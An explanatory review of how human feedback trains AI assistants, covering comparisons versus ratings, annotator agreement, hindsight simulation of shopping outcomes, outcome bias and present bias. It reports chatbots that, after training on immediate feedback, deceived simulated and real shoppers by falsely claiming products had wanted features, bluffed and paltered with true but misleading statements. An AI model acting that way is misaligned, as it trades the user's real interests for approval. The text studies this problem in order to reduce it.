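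Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, tested scores against comparisons using 150 Chinese paintings in three categories. Five experts in each category judged the paintings both ways on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. The researchers turned each expert's judgements into a ranking and used Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, to measure how well the experts agreed. W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality, and the advantage tended to be larger for more subjective qualities.

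Comparisons had a built-in advantage because, for each quality, each expert compared a painting about 24 times but scored it only once. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons still did better when the number of judgements was equal. But the experts were judging beauty, and better agreement about beauty need not mean fewer missed errors, since evaluators also agree when they all overlook the same false date.

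Comparisons can rank paintings but cannot show whether the best one deserves a 5 or a 3, so the researchers used paintings that the experts had scored alike as fixed points on the scale. With these fixed points, two methods of turning comparisons into scores differed by an average of 0.16 points on a five-point scale, down from 0.28 without them.

Comparisons can also pick up differences that a short scale hides. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected both scores and comparisons for the same pairs of AI answers. Three to five annotators judged most pairs. They scored each answer on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then said which answer was better and by how much. In 45.5 per cent of pairs with equal helpfulness scores, annotators still consistently preferred one answer. For example, a fully correct answer and one with a minor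 factual slip might both get a 4, and only a comparison would separate them.

But some of the differences that comparisons show may not be real. Annotators in this project could not call two valid answers equal. In the formatting test by Tripathi and colleagues, judges could call a tie between equally compliant answers but nearly always chose a winner. Comparisons can also take more work. Scoring five answers takes five judgments, while comparing every pair takes ten.

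For training, Wang and colleagues found that the two kinds of data worked about equally well. They trained reward models from the same language model on the same answers, then tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers:

| Data used to train the reward model | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores only | 93.0 |
| Scores for all five qualities | 92.4 |
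| Comparisons, without how much better | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, with how much better | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness scores, then comparisons with how much better | 93.7 |

A model trained on comparisons nearly matched one trained on helpfulness scores, but only when training accounted for how much better the preferred answer was. Training on both kinds of data worked best. This fits Whitfill and Slocum's earlier finding that a plain choice leaves out useful information about how strong the preference is.

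The test cannot show what would happen if people rated each answer in isolation, because the same annotators gave both the scores and the preferences with both answers in view. They gave the scores first, and their preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. Two datasets that similar would probably produce similar reward models, even if ratings made in isolation were quite different.

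Agreement between annotators also depended heavily on which data Wang and colleagues discarded. The raw preferences scored 0.489 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped the pairs where even those three were far apart, which raised agreement to 0.843. Removing pairs with no overall preference raised it to 0.878.

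This kind of filtering is reasonable if the odd one out was careless, but it can backfire when only a minority notices an error. If each of five evaluators has a 20 per cent chance of noticing, at least three of them will notice only about 6 per cent of the time. In most other cases, keeping the three most similar judgements would discard the judgements of those who noticed the error, and the data would look more reliable as a result.

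### Asking about accuracy separately

A separate accuracy question prevents good writing from making up for an error that someone has noticed. The shopper in the television example could give the warm answer a 5 for friendliness and a 1 for accuracy, and the developer could decide how much each score should count. The separate question does not help if the shopper cannot see the specifications, because they would probably give the warm answer a 5 for accuracy too.

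It can, however, preserve what a minority has noticed. If five evaluators each have a 20 per cent chance of noticing an error, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one of them will (1 − 0.8⁵). A developer who sent every answer with even one complaint to a fact-checker would catch far more errors than one who followed the majority. But if each evaluator wrongly marks 5 per cent of accurate answers, about 23 per cent of accurate answers would also go to the fact-checker. These figures assume that evaluators judge independently, and 67 per cent is too optimistic for errors that nearly everyone finds hard to notice.

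People also find it difficult to judge accuracy separately from other qualities. As an attention check, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo sometimes showed crowdworkers a text that answered a different request. They told the workers to judge its facts regardless of the request, but the workers still marked more factual errors in such texts, perhaps because they decided that the text was bad and then assumed that it was also inaccurate. An accuracy score can therefore partly reflect general quality.

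Asking about errors first may make people weigh accuracy more heavily in their overall score. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, the crowdworkers who marked faults also gave overall scores, which followed the marked faults more closely than the other group's scores did. The researchers attribute this to priming, meaning the questions drew attention to those faults. But the same people marked the faults and gave the scores, so the two would probably have matched more closely even without priming. A better test would use texts with known errors, and ask one group about accuracy before the overall score and another group afterwards.

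It is also uncertain whether separate scores improve training. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, adding scores for correctness and three other qualities lowered the RewardBench result from 93.0 to 92.4. The result on the benchmark's mathematics and code section, where accuracy matters most, fell from 95.8 to 95.1. These differences are small, and the researchers added all four scores at once, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of asking about correctness.

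Another way to give accuracy more weight is to tell annotators to do so. The guidelines for HelpSteer2-Preference put correctness second only to following instructions, ahead of formatting and clarity. If only one answer was correct, annotators were supposed to call it "much better". They also had to write down their reasons, which the researchers sorted with a language model. About 61 per cent of the reasons discussed correctness or completeness, while only 6 per cent mentioned qualities such as friendliness or humour and 1 per cent mentioned agreement with the user.

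By contrast, agreement with the user was among the strongest predictors of people's choices in HH-RLHF. The guidelines may explain the difference, but stated reasons are weaker evidence than choices, and annotators who knew the rules had good reason to cite them. Guidelines also set how much weight annotators should give accuracy. That is useful to a developer who has already decided to build a truthful assistant, but the resulting data cannot show how much ordinary users care about truth.

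### Checking aids and expert raters

Tools that help people check facts mainly raise the detection rate. In Findeis and colleagues' experiment with planted errors, web search sometimes made GPT-4o a much better judge, but people may need more than access to a search engine. The crowdworkers who missed most of the errors in ordinary texts had also been told to search. A tool that looks up each claim and shows the relevant passage would save them effort, and they might use it more than a search engine.

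Such a tool can also mislead people when it is wrong. Hosking and his co-authors cite Chenglei Si and colleagues, who found that people rely too much on a language model's explanations when these are convincing but incorrect. Developers should therefore measure how often people catch errors that the tool misses, as well as how often they catch errors overall, because a tool could raise the overall rate while making people stop checking for themselves.

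Experts can detect more errors because they know more, although the best figures here come from researchers checking texts in their own experiment. The researchers found factual errors in 20.3 per cent of ordinary texts, while crowdworkers found them in 4.3 per cent. Part of that gap may come from extra time and care rather than expertise. If so, paying ordinary evaluators to spend longer might achieve much of the same improvement.

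Expert judgement is slow and expensive to collect. Hosking and his co-authors checked only 300 examples for each kind of error, while crowdworkers covered all 1,500 texts. The 15 art experts who worked with Zhao and colleagues made 45,900 comparisons, or 3,060 each, to rank 150 paintings. Models are far cheaper. Bansal and colleagues paid about $150 for 24,600 scores from GPT-3.5, or 0.6 cents each, but a model that misses errors will quickly produce misleading data.

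Experts may also weight accuracy differently from the people who will use the assistant. An engineer might care a lot about an error in a television's specifications that wouldn't bother most shoppers. It therefore makes sense for experts to find and explain the errors, and for ordinary users to rate how much each one matters to them. Those ratings would reflect what users value, because they would no longer depend on whether users had spotted the errors themselves. This works only for errors that an expert can identify when the answer is rated, and some advice can't be checked until someone has followed it.

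## Judging an answer after its consequences are known

The television shopper can't tell that the warm answer is false while reading it, but may find out once the set is on the wall. Evaluators who judge the answer at that point should penalize the error, and in experiments with shopping chatbots they do. Those experiments still had evaluators compare two answers and changed only what they knew, which suggests that false answers win there because evaluators lack information, not because they are comparing answers. In hindsight, though, lucky advice looks as good as sound advice, and some errors never come to light.

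### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues distinguish what a person expects from an answer and what actually comes of it. The hindsight value, U, adds up how good each later moment turns out to be for the person:

U = γ^k r_k + γ^(k+1) r_(k+1) + … + γ^(k+N) r_(k+N)

Here k is the moment when the conversation ends, N is the number of further steps the evaluator sees, and r_t is how good things are for the person at step t. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count less.

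The foresight value is what the person expects U to be when the conversation ends. It averages over the possible states of the world, s, using the person's own belief b(s) about how likely each one is:

Foresight value = Σ b(s) × E[U | s]

An answer can change b(s), so it can raise the foresight value without improving the outcome. Suppose an 8K set is worth 1 to the shopper, a set that isn't 8K is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the warm answer leaves the shopper 90 per cent sure that the set is 8K, its foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The plain answer leads to no purchase and is worth 0, so the warm answer wins. But the set isn't 8K, so in hindsight the warm answer is worth −1 and loses. The warm answer still affects the hindsight value because it led the shopper to buy, but the shopper's mistaken belief no longer raises that value.

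A developer can't observe real consequences for every training example, so Liang and colleagues replace the person's belief with q(s), the estimate of a simulator that never reads the conversation:

Expected hindsight value = Σ q(s) × E[U | s]

Suppose the simulator doesn't know this set's resolution and assumes that three in ten such sets are 8K. The purchase is then worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, which is still worse than buying nothing. The chatbot cannot raise that figure by writing more warmly. Liang and colleagues therefore argue that even an inaccurate simulator removes the incentive to mislead.

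The simulator still has to be accurate enough to rank the answers correctly. If seven in ten simulated sets were 8K, the purchase would be worth 0.4 and the false answer would rank first. A chatbot might also learn to recommend whichever brands the simulator overrates, without deceiving the shopper about anything else.

Liang and colleagues also prove that evaluators who look further ahead make choices closer to those of someone who sees every consequence. An evaluator who looks N steps ahead misjudges the difference in value between two outcomes by at most γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ). If γ is 0.9 and each step is worth between −1 and 1, this limit is 18 for an evaluator who looks no steps ahead, 2.2 for 20 steps and 0.09 for 50. The proof covers consequences that come too late for the evaluator to see, but not those that arrive in time and go unnoticed.

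### Training on simulated purchases

Letting thousands of people make bad purchases would be expensive and hard to justify, so Liang and colleagues simulated the shoppers as well as the outcomes. They call the method Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS). It works like this:

1. A simulated shopper with one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, asks a shop's chatbot about three products. The chatbot has a table of their features, sometimes with gaps. The shopper sees the prices at most.
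2. The shopper buys one of the products or leaves with nothing.
3. A shopper who bought something learns whether it meets the requirement.
4. The shopper does the same at a second shop, then says which shop's service was more satisfactory.
5. A training algorithm uses many such choices to adjust the chatbot.

For comparison, the researchers trained other chatbots on immediate feedback, which leaves out step 3. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shoppers. Each chatbot had 11,000 comparisons, 10,000 of them for training, and the researchers tested the trained chatbots on 1,200 further scenarios.

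True utility was scored as in the television example, from −1 for the wrong product to 1 for the right one. If the shopper also wanted a low price, the right product scored less than 1 when a cheaper one would also have met the shopper's needs. Training one Llama-2 chatbot on immediate feedback raised its average satisfaction rating to 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, while its true utility fell to −0.71. At least 71 per cent of its simulated customers must therefore have bought a product without the feature they needed. When the same model was trained on hindsight feedback, its ratings stayed high and its true utility was 0.18.

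That chatbot learned through proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a separate reward model. Training with direct preference optimization on immediate feedback did less damage, but it also produced the gap between satisfaction and utility.

### Real people, before and after they learned the facts

The researchers then tested two Llama-3-8B chatbots, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on hindsight feedback, with 200 people. In each of ten scenarios, ten people used each chatbot. Participants read what they were supposed to need, chose which questions to ask, and received replies the chatbot had generated in advance. They decided whether to buy, then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers next learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product,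 and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

At first, people were about equally satisfied with both chatbots, even though the one trained on immediate feedback had a hallucination rate of 80 per cent across the ten scenarios and the hindsight-trained one had a rate of zero. These first ratings had a detectable relation to how well the customer had actually done only for the hindsight-trained chatbot.

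The averages and standard deviations for true utility are enough to estimate roughly what people bought, assuming nobody lost points for overpaying. Of every 100 people who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, about 47 bought the wrong product, 31 the right one and 22 nothing. With the hindsight-trained chatbot, about 6 bought the wrong product, 49 the right one and 45 nothing.

People who bought nothing had little reason to change their ratings, because they learned nothing new before the second one. If none of them did, buyers must have lowered their ratings of the first chatbot by about 1.4 points on average, more than the table suggests. The second chatbot's steady ratings are also less impressive, because nearly half of its users bought nothing and had no outcome to react to.

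A hundred people used each chatbot, but the sample is also effectively smaller than that because they all saw replies from the same ten scenarios. Participants had been told that the feature was essential, so their anger at a false claim can't show how much ordinary shoppers care about such claims. The study does show that people given a reason to care still rewarded falsehoods until they learned the facts.

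### What the experiment changed

Both chatbots learned from pairwise comparisons. The shoppers who made the comparisons differed only in whether they knew how their purchases had turned out. So comparisons can train a much more truthful chatbot when evaluators have the relevant facts, and the pairwise format did not cause the other chatbot's deception.

The 200 participants gave absolute ratings both before and after they learned the outcome. Before they learned it, they rated the deceptive chatbot slightly higher than the truthful one. Absolute ratings failed here in the same way as pairwise comparisons, because evaluators using either method could not penalize an error they had no means of noticing.

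The form of feedback may still matter. Liang and colleagues did not train a chatbot on ratings of single conversations, so we can't tell from their results whether that would have made it more or less deceptive. They also chose a setting where customers can't see the products' features, so the detection rate is close to zero. Comparing answers could help or hurt when evaluators notice some errors.

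Participants in the human study gave their second ratings only minutes after the first, since the median participant finished in just under five minutes. None of them had to live with a television they had chosen. The ratings therefore changed because participants had new information, and had little to do with delay or the experience of living with a mistake. A useful further test would show evaluators the product table before they judge the conversation. If a chatbot trained on those judgments were equally truthful, simulating the purchase would be just one way of supplying the facts.

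### Does the effect spread beyond shopping?

Training the models only on shopping conversations also changed how they answered unrelated questions. Liang and colleagues tested them on a version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions meant to elicit common falsehoods, with one true and one false option per question. The hindsight-trained models did better than the original models, while those trained on immediate feedback did worse. But a multiple-choice test can't show whether a model would volunteer an unwelcome truth to a user.

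The version that Liang and colleagues published in July 2026 adds restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. It also adds two broader tests, HaluEval for invented information and TrustLLM for several aspects of trustworthiness. Hindsight training again did better than the alternatives on all of these. In the new settings, someone still asks for a recommendation, and the simulation can determine whether it was suitable. A question about history or a request for comments on an essay involves no purchase to simulate.

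The use of simulated shoppers is another reason for caution. Liang and colleagues compared the simulated shoppers' choices with those of real people in ten scenarios, each judged by 30 people. The model agreed with the human majority about which shop was better in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95 per cent of the time. But a model that agreed with the majority three times in four would have about a 6 per cent chance of agreeing in all ten, and a majority vote doesn't show how much people disagreed.

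The 2026 paper *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* starts from the problem that a description of a user can look reasonable but fail to reproduce what that user does. Its method compares simulated conversations with the real one and rewrites the description where they differ. Checking simulated shoppers this way would require records of how real customers reacted to their purchases, which is the data the simulation was supposed to replace.

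An AI judge that doesn't see the outcomes may also reward bad advice. In *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026), a language model gave its highest ranking to the system whose advice led to the worst outcomes. That system recommended too many interventions, in long and confident prose. The evidence is limited because the outcomes were simulated and the paper promotes a competing system.

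### What immediate feedback did to the chatbots' claims

A chatbot that says a 4K TV is 8K may no longer have accurate information about the products, or it may have that information but no longer report it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Machine Bullshit*, whose title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth.

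The researchers took the 1,200 shopping scenarios and wrote three versions of each. In one, the chatbot's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted. In another, it showed that the product lacked the feature, and in the third, the entry was missing. They then counted how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature, before and after RLHF with immediate feedback:

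| The chatbot's information | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Entry missing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, the chatbot claimed most of the time that the product had the feature, regardless of what its information showed. To estimate what the chatbot believed, the researchers asked it a multiple-choice question about the product and recorded the probability it gave each option. These beliefs changed much less than its claims did.

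The Bullshit Index measures how weakly a model's claims are related to its beliefs. It is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between the probability the model gives to a statement and whether it claims that the statement is true. A model whose claims closely follow its beliefs scores near 0, as does a consistent liar, whose claims are the reverse of its beliefs. A model whose claims are unrelated to its beliefs scores near 1. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. The chatbot had therefore become less honest as well as less truthful, to the extent that multiple-choice probabilities reveal what a model believes.

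Some of the harm came from paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Answers that paltered lowered the customer's true utility by 0.49 before RLHF and by 0.89 after, on the scale where the right and wrong products are 2 points apart. The harm from unverified claims barely changed, at 0.58 before and 0.53 after.

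An evaluator who checks one sentence at a time could give full marks for accuracy to a paltering answer, which misleads through true statements. A customer who ends up with the wrong product because of that answer has reason to mark it down. Ratings given after the consequences are known can therefore reveal deception that a separate accuracy score might miss.

Paltering is hard to identify, though. The researchers used a language model to label the answers, and people given the same task hardly agreed with each other (Krippendorff's α between 0.03 and 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Liang and colleagues also tested only chatbots trained on immediate feedback, so it is not yet known how much hindsight training would reduce paltering.

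### Lucky advice and sound advice

A television's resolution is fixed before a customer asks about it, so a chatbot that calls a 4K television 8K is wrong. Much other advice concerns things nobody can know yet, such as whether an operation will succeed. In those cases, a bad result doesn't prove that the advice was bad.

Outcome bias is people's tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the outcome adds nothing relevant to what they already know. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. The students' average rating was 0.85 when they read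 that the man survived and −0.05 when they read that he died.

The students knew the odds in both versions and had instructions to judge the thinking behind the decision. Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the outcome, success raised the rating by 0.70 on average. Students rated the successful version higher 44 per cent of the time, the unsuccessful version higher 9 per cent of the time, and the two equally otherwise. In the same series of experiments, people asked whether outcomes should affect their ratings felt that outcomes should not.

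The experiment had only twenty students, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it with 692 people and found the effect again (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023). Lewis and Simmons (2020) describe the effect as pervasive.

Even a perfectly fair judge would sometimes reward the wrong advice if all they saw was one result. Suppose sound advice works 80 per cent of the time and poor advice 60 per cent, and the results are independent. If one person follows each, there are four possibilities:

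| | Poor advice works | Poor advice fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound advice works** | 48% | 32% |
| **Sound advice fails** | 12% | 8% |

The poor advice looks better in 12 per cent of cases, the sound advice looks better in 32 per cent, and the rest are ties. So when the results differ, the poor advice looks better 27 per cent of the time (12 / 44).

More cases reduce this problem. If 25 people follow each piece of advice, the chance that the poor advice has more successes falls to about 4 per cent. A reward model that learns from thousands of similar questions can average out luck in the same way, but it can't do this for unusual questions or rare disasters. If a risky shortcut saves time for 99 people in 100 and badly injures the other, nearly everyone who rates it in hindsight will favour it.

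Simulation helps here because it can run the same decision many times, while a real patient has only one outcome. An evaluator could see that an operation succeeded in 92 runs and killed the patient in 8, and judge the advice on that basis. But the simulator's odds would have to be right, which is much harder to achieve for surgery than for a shop with a complete product table.

Baron and Hershey accept that judges can sometimes learn from outcomes. When a judge doesn't know what the adviser knew, a bad outcome is some evidence that the adviser had reason to expect it. They add that outcomes are especially useful when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. This applies to an AI assistant that has learned to make itself look good.

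People who judge an answer after its consequences are known can still reward a bluff. In *Machine Bullshit*, the trained chatbot usually claimed that a product had the feature a customer wanted, even when it had no information about that feature. Some of those products would turn out to have it, and their buyers would be satisfied. To discourage bluffing, developers would have to check whether the chatbot had grounds for its claim as well as whether the customer was happy.

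### Waiting for real consequences

Liang and colleagues argued in the first version of their paper, from 2024, that simply delaying human feedback reduces the problem in theory. Few researchers have tried this with real consequences, and studies that follow people over time mostly measure something other than whether the advice was right.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot daily for five days. They measured how close participants felt to the chatbot, how much participants relied on it and whether they regretted what they had told it, but not how its advice turned out. Participants' views of the chatbot's competence and usefulness depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them.

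If people's opinion of an assistant changes simply because they use it more, a rating given after a week will differ from an immediate one even if they have learned nothing about how the advice turned out. To control for this, researchers would need a second group who had used the assistant for just as long but did not yet know the result.

In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people who had one session with a chatbot designed to challenge their beliefs about a breakup were less distressed after seven days than people who only filled in questionnaires. The advantage was smaller after a month, and both groups kept improving after the first week. If asked a month later whether the chatbot had helped, a participant might credit it with a recovery that would have happened anyway. Only the comparison with the other group could show how much of the recovery was due to the chatbot.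 The trial measured distress, which can fall whether or not the new beliefs are true.

Waiting for real consequences is also expensive. Liang and colleagues paid participants $1.10 each, so 11,000 human judgements at that rate would cost about $12,000. Buying each participant a $1,000 television would add $11 million. Generating the simulated data took more than two days but didn't require customers or televisions. A developer who waits a month for each judgement may have replaced the model before the results arrive, and the people who reply after a month may not be typical of those who took the advice. Their priorities may also have changed, so they would weigh accuracy differently even with the same facts.

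Developers of AI agents can avoid waiting for a customer's verdict when an action has an immediate result. *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that scores an action again with its result in view, such as the product page an agent opens while shopping for a navy shirt. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) trains an agent to act more like a version of itself that has seen what happened next. It notes that such feedback shows what an action led to but not what the right action would have been. However, a product page can't show whether the customer will still like the shirt in a month.

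### Errors that never surface

Hindsight helps evaluators catch an error only if they can see its consequences. In one test scenario, a shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot told them that the only suitable one cost $950, although another with adjustable racks cost $770. The shopper bought the $950 machine, which did have adjustable racks. Since shoppers in training learned only about the product they had bought, they would not have found out about the cheaper one.

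A chatbot could also say that none of the televisions is 8K when one of them is, and the shopper would leave with nothing and never find out. In a comparison between two shops, this chatbot would probably beat one that sold the shopper a 4K set, even though both said something false. Training of this kind may make a chatbot too ready to say no. The human study can't show whether that happened, because the roughly 45% of participants who bought nothing may have been right not to buy.

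Liang and colleagues also tried "oracle hindsight", in which the simulated shopper receives full information after the purchase. In those simulations, satisfaction and true utility rose together. Doing this for real customers would mean checking the facts about everything the assistant mentioned or left out, which is practical for a few hundred answers but not for millions. A developer could do it for a random sample of customers, including those who bought nothing, then tell them the findings and ask them to rate the answer again. The difference between their ratings before and after would show how much ordinary hindsight misses.

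## When the wish for truth changes with time

Someone who turns against a pleasing answer after a week may have learned a new fact, as the television buyers did when they found out that their sets were 4K. Other people know from the start that an answer is too kind, but they enjoy it anyway and regret it once they face the consequences. They gave the pleasure of the moment more weight than they would have given it in advance.

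Both people could give the same ratings in hindsight, but better information would help only the first. Economists have good evidence that people weigh the present and the future inconsistently when they choose food or films. There is much less evidence about AI answers. Many people like an assistant that agrees with them, but it is unclear whether they would choose a different kind in advance.

### The same choice tonight and next week

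Present bias means giving extra weight to what happens now over everything later. O'Donoghue and Rabin illustrate it in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. In February, almost anyone would choose the seven hours, but on 1 April most people would put the work off.

Ordinary impatience can't explain that switch. In the standard economic model, each extra day of waiting reduces a reward's value by the same proportion, so bringing both dates closer by the same amount never changes which reward a person prefers. The model also gives absurd results when people are impatient over short periods. In *Present Bias*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) point out that someone who cared just 1 per cent more about today than about tomorrow would, at that constant rate, care about 40 times as much about today as about the same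 day next year (0.99³⁶⁵ is about 0.026).

Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, used a formula that allows for the switch:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is how good things are for the person now, u₁ is how good they will be in the next period, and so on. The factor δ represents ordinary patience and shrinks the value a little more with each period. The factor β reduces the value of everything after the present by the same proportion. With β at 0.6 and δ at 0.99, the weights are 1 for now and 0.594, 0.588 and 0.582 for the next three periods. The weight falls by about 40 per cent between now and the next period, and then by only 1 per cent per period. Laibson called this quasi-hyperbolic discounting because it resembles the hyperbolic curve that psychologists had found in the choices of animals and people.

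Suppose a writer has finished a novel that isn't ready for publishers and can show it to either of two AI assistants. One praises everything, while the other would say that the book needs another draft. The writer knows this, but praise is still pleasant, and it would lead the writer to send the book out too early. The praise is worth 5 tonight, and the rejections will cost 8 later. The honest verdict is worth 0. With β at 0.6 and, for simplicity, δ at 1, the value of praise tonight is:

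5 − 0.6 × 8 = 0.2

Praise narrowly wins. But if the writer decides today which assistant will read the book next week, the pleasure and the rejections both lie in the future, so β reduces both:

0.6 × 5 − 0.6 × 8 = −1.8

Now the honest assistant wins, although the writer knows exactly the same facts.

A second writer has no present bias (β is 1) but believes the praise and expects no rejections. This writer values the praise at 5 for either date. Learning the truth lowers that to 5 − 8 = −3, again for either date. The table shows the value of praise in each case:

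| | Praise tonight | Praise next week |
|---|---|---|
| No present bias, believes the praise | 5 | 5 |
| No present bias, knows better | −3 | −3 |
| Present bias, believes the praise | 5 | 3 |
| Present bias, knows better | 0.2 | −1.8 |

Only the writer in the bottom row wants praise tonight and honesty next week.

With a cost of 8 and β at 0.6, a present-biased writer is inconsistent only if the pleasure of praise is worth between 4.8 and 8. Below that range, the writer picks the honest assistant for either date, and above it, the flatterer. The result also depends on β. Laibson's 2010 lecture, *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, gives an estimate of 0.70, based on how households save and borrow. At that value, praise tonight is worth 5 − 5.6 = −0.6, so the writer picks the honest assistant. But O'Donoghue and Rabin warn that such estimates depend on the length of the periods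 in the data, so a figure from household finances is a poor guide to choices about an evening with a chatbot.

People also differ in how well they foresee their own behaviour. A naive writer keeps planning to ask the honest assistant tomorrow, while a sophisticated one knows that tomorrow will be no different and might give the book to a blunt friend before the temptation arises. Awareness doesn't always help. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's model of an activity that a person does exactly once, sophisticated people took an immediate reward sooner than naive people did, because they expected to give in later anyway and so saw less point in waiting.

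### Films, fruit and chocolate

*Mixing virtue and vice* (Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman, 1999) defines a vice as an option with a small immediate reward and a large delayed cost, and a virtue as one with a small immediate cost and a large delayed reward. By these definitions, flattery that leads to a bad decision is a vice, and an unwelcome correction can be a virtue.

In one study, people chose from 24 films, some light, such as *Four Weddings and a Funeral*, and some serious, such as *Schindler's List*. According to Laibson's lecture, 66 per cent chose a light film for that night, 37 per cent chose one for the next Wednesday, and 29 per cent for the Wednesday after that. Laibson shows how present bias could produce this pattern. Suppose the light film gives an immediate benefit of 7, while the serious one gives 4 immediately and another 4 later, and people count any future benefit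 at half its value (β = 0.5). The light film is then worth more for tonight, by 7 to 6, but the serious film is worth more for next week, by 4 to 3.5.

People knew what kind of film they were choosing, so missing information is an unlikely explanation. A taste for variety, which the researchers were also studying, may account for some of the shift, since someone who has picked a comedy for tonight may want something different next week. In a simpler experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, which Laibson also describes, 74 per cent of people chose fruit over chocolate for the following week, but 70 per cent chose chocolate when they were going to eat it straight away.

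Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, looked for the same pattern in the records of 4,474 customers of an Australian DVD rental company. Customers queued films in advance, had three at home at a time, and could keep them as long as they liked, so they ordered for the future but decided each evening what to watch. Volunteers had rated how much a person should watch each film and how much a person would want to.

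Over four months and about 100,000 rentals, customers kept "should" films longer than "want" films. They were also slightly more likely to return two films in reverse order if they had rented the "should" film first. The gap in how long they kept the two kinds of film narrowed as they gained experience with the service, so people may learn to allow for their present bias.

Present bias can affect choices between rewards only minutes apart. Laibson describes an experiment with very thirsty people, 60 per cent of whom preferred juice now to twice as much in five minutes. Only 30 per cent preferred juice in 20 minutes to twice as much in 25.

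People usually compare AI answers right after reading them, but present bias affects their choice only if they enjoy the pleasing answer themselves and will later suffer its consequences. A user who asks about their own novel enjoys the praise and later receives the rejections, but a crowdworker judging praise for someone else's novel experiences neither. Even that user may want praise just as much when choosing a week ahead, and then present bias doesn't explain the preference.

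Changing the form of the question, such as from comparisons to ratings, would not remove present bias. A writer who prefers praise tonight would probably also rate it higher tonight.

### What developers can infer from engagement

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who eats nearly all the potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, even though the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest might have welcomed a refill.

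Their model of online platforms divides a user into an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2". The user goes through a stream of posts or videos. After each one, there is a probability p that system 1 carries the user on to the next without any thought. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. Each item has an average value v to system 2 until the user has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that the user, on reflection, still wants more. Staying for an item costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. If the user visits at all, the averages are:

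Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers those that came after the user had had enough. The platform can measure the session length but not the benefit.

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1, q is 0.8 and p is 0. The average session lasts five items and gives the user a benefit of 2.5. The platform could lengthen it to six items by offering content that stays interesting for longer (q = 0.83), which would raise the benefit to 3, or by offering more compulsive content (p = 0.5), which would lower the benefit to 1.5. Sessions would keep growing as the content became more compulsive, until p passed about 0.71. The benefit would then be negative, and the user would stop coming. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some heavy users quit "cold turkey".

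The model is about feeds, and a chatbot user, who has to type each message, has more chances to stop than someone scrolling a feed. But a developer who treats longer conversations as proof of better answers makes the same inference as the host with the chips.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several checks. A platform could survey people after a session to see whether longer sessions leave them better off, or ask how much time they had wanted to spend. It could count how many people come back as well as how long they stay. It could also insert a break, because people who leave at the first interruption were probably staying on impulse.

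These checks work only if users can judge what they are getting. In the model, system 2 correctly estimates how much a visit will be worth. But someone who believes a false answer could stay as long as they intended, report being satisfied and come back the next day. The checks could therefore reveal a conflict between impulse and reflection, but not an error the user never noticed.

### Choosing not to know

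People pass up the truth for reasons other than present bias. One is that beliefs can be pleasant or painful in themselves. In *Information Avoidance* (2017), Russell Golman, David Hagmann and George Loewenstein review evidence that people avoid information even when it is free and could help them make better decisions. For example, investors check their portfolios less often when markets fall, and many people at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited illness, decline to be tested.

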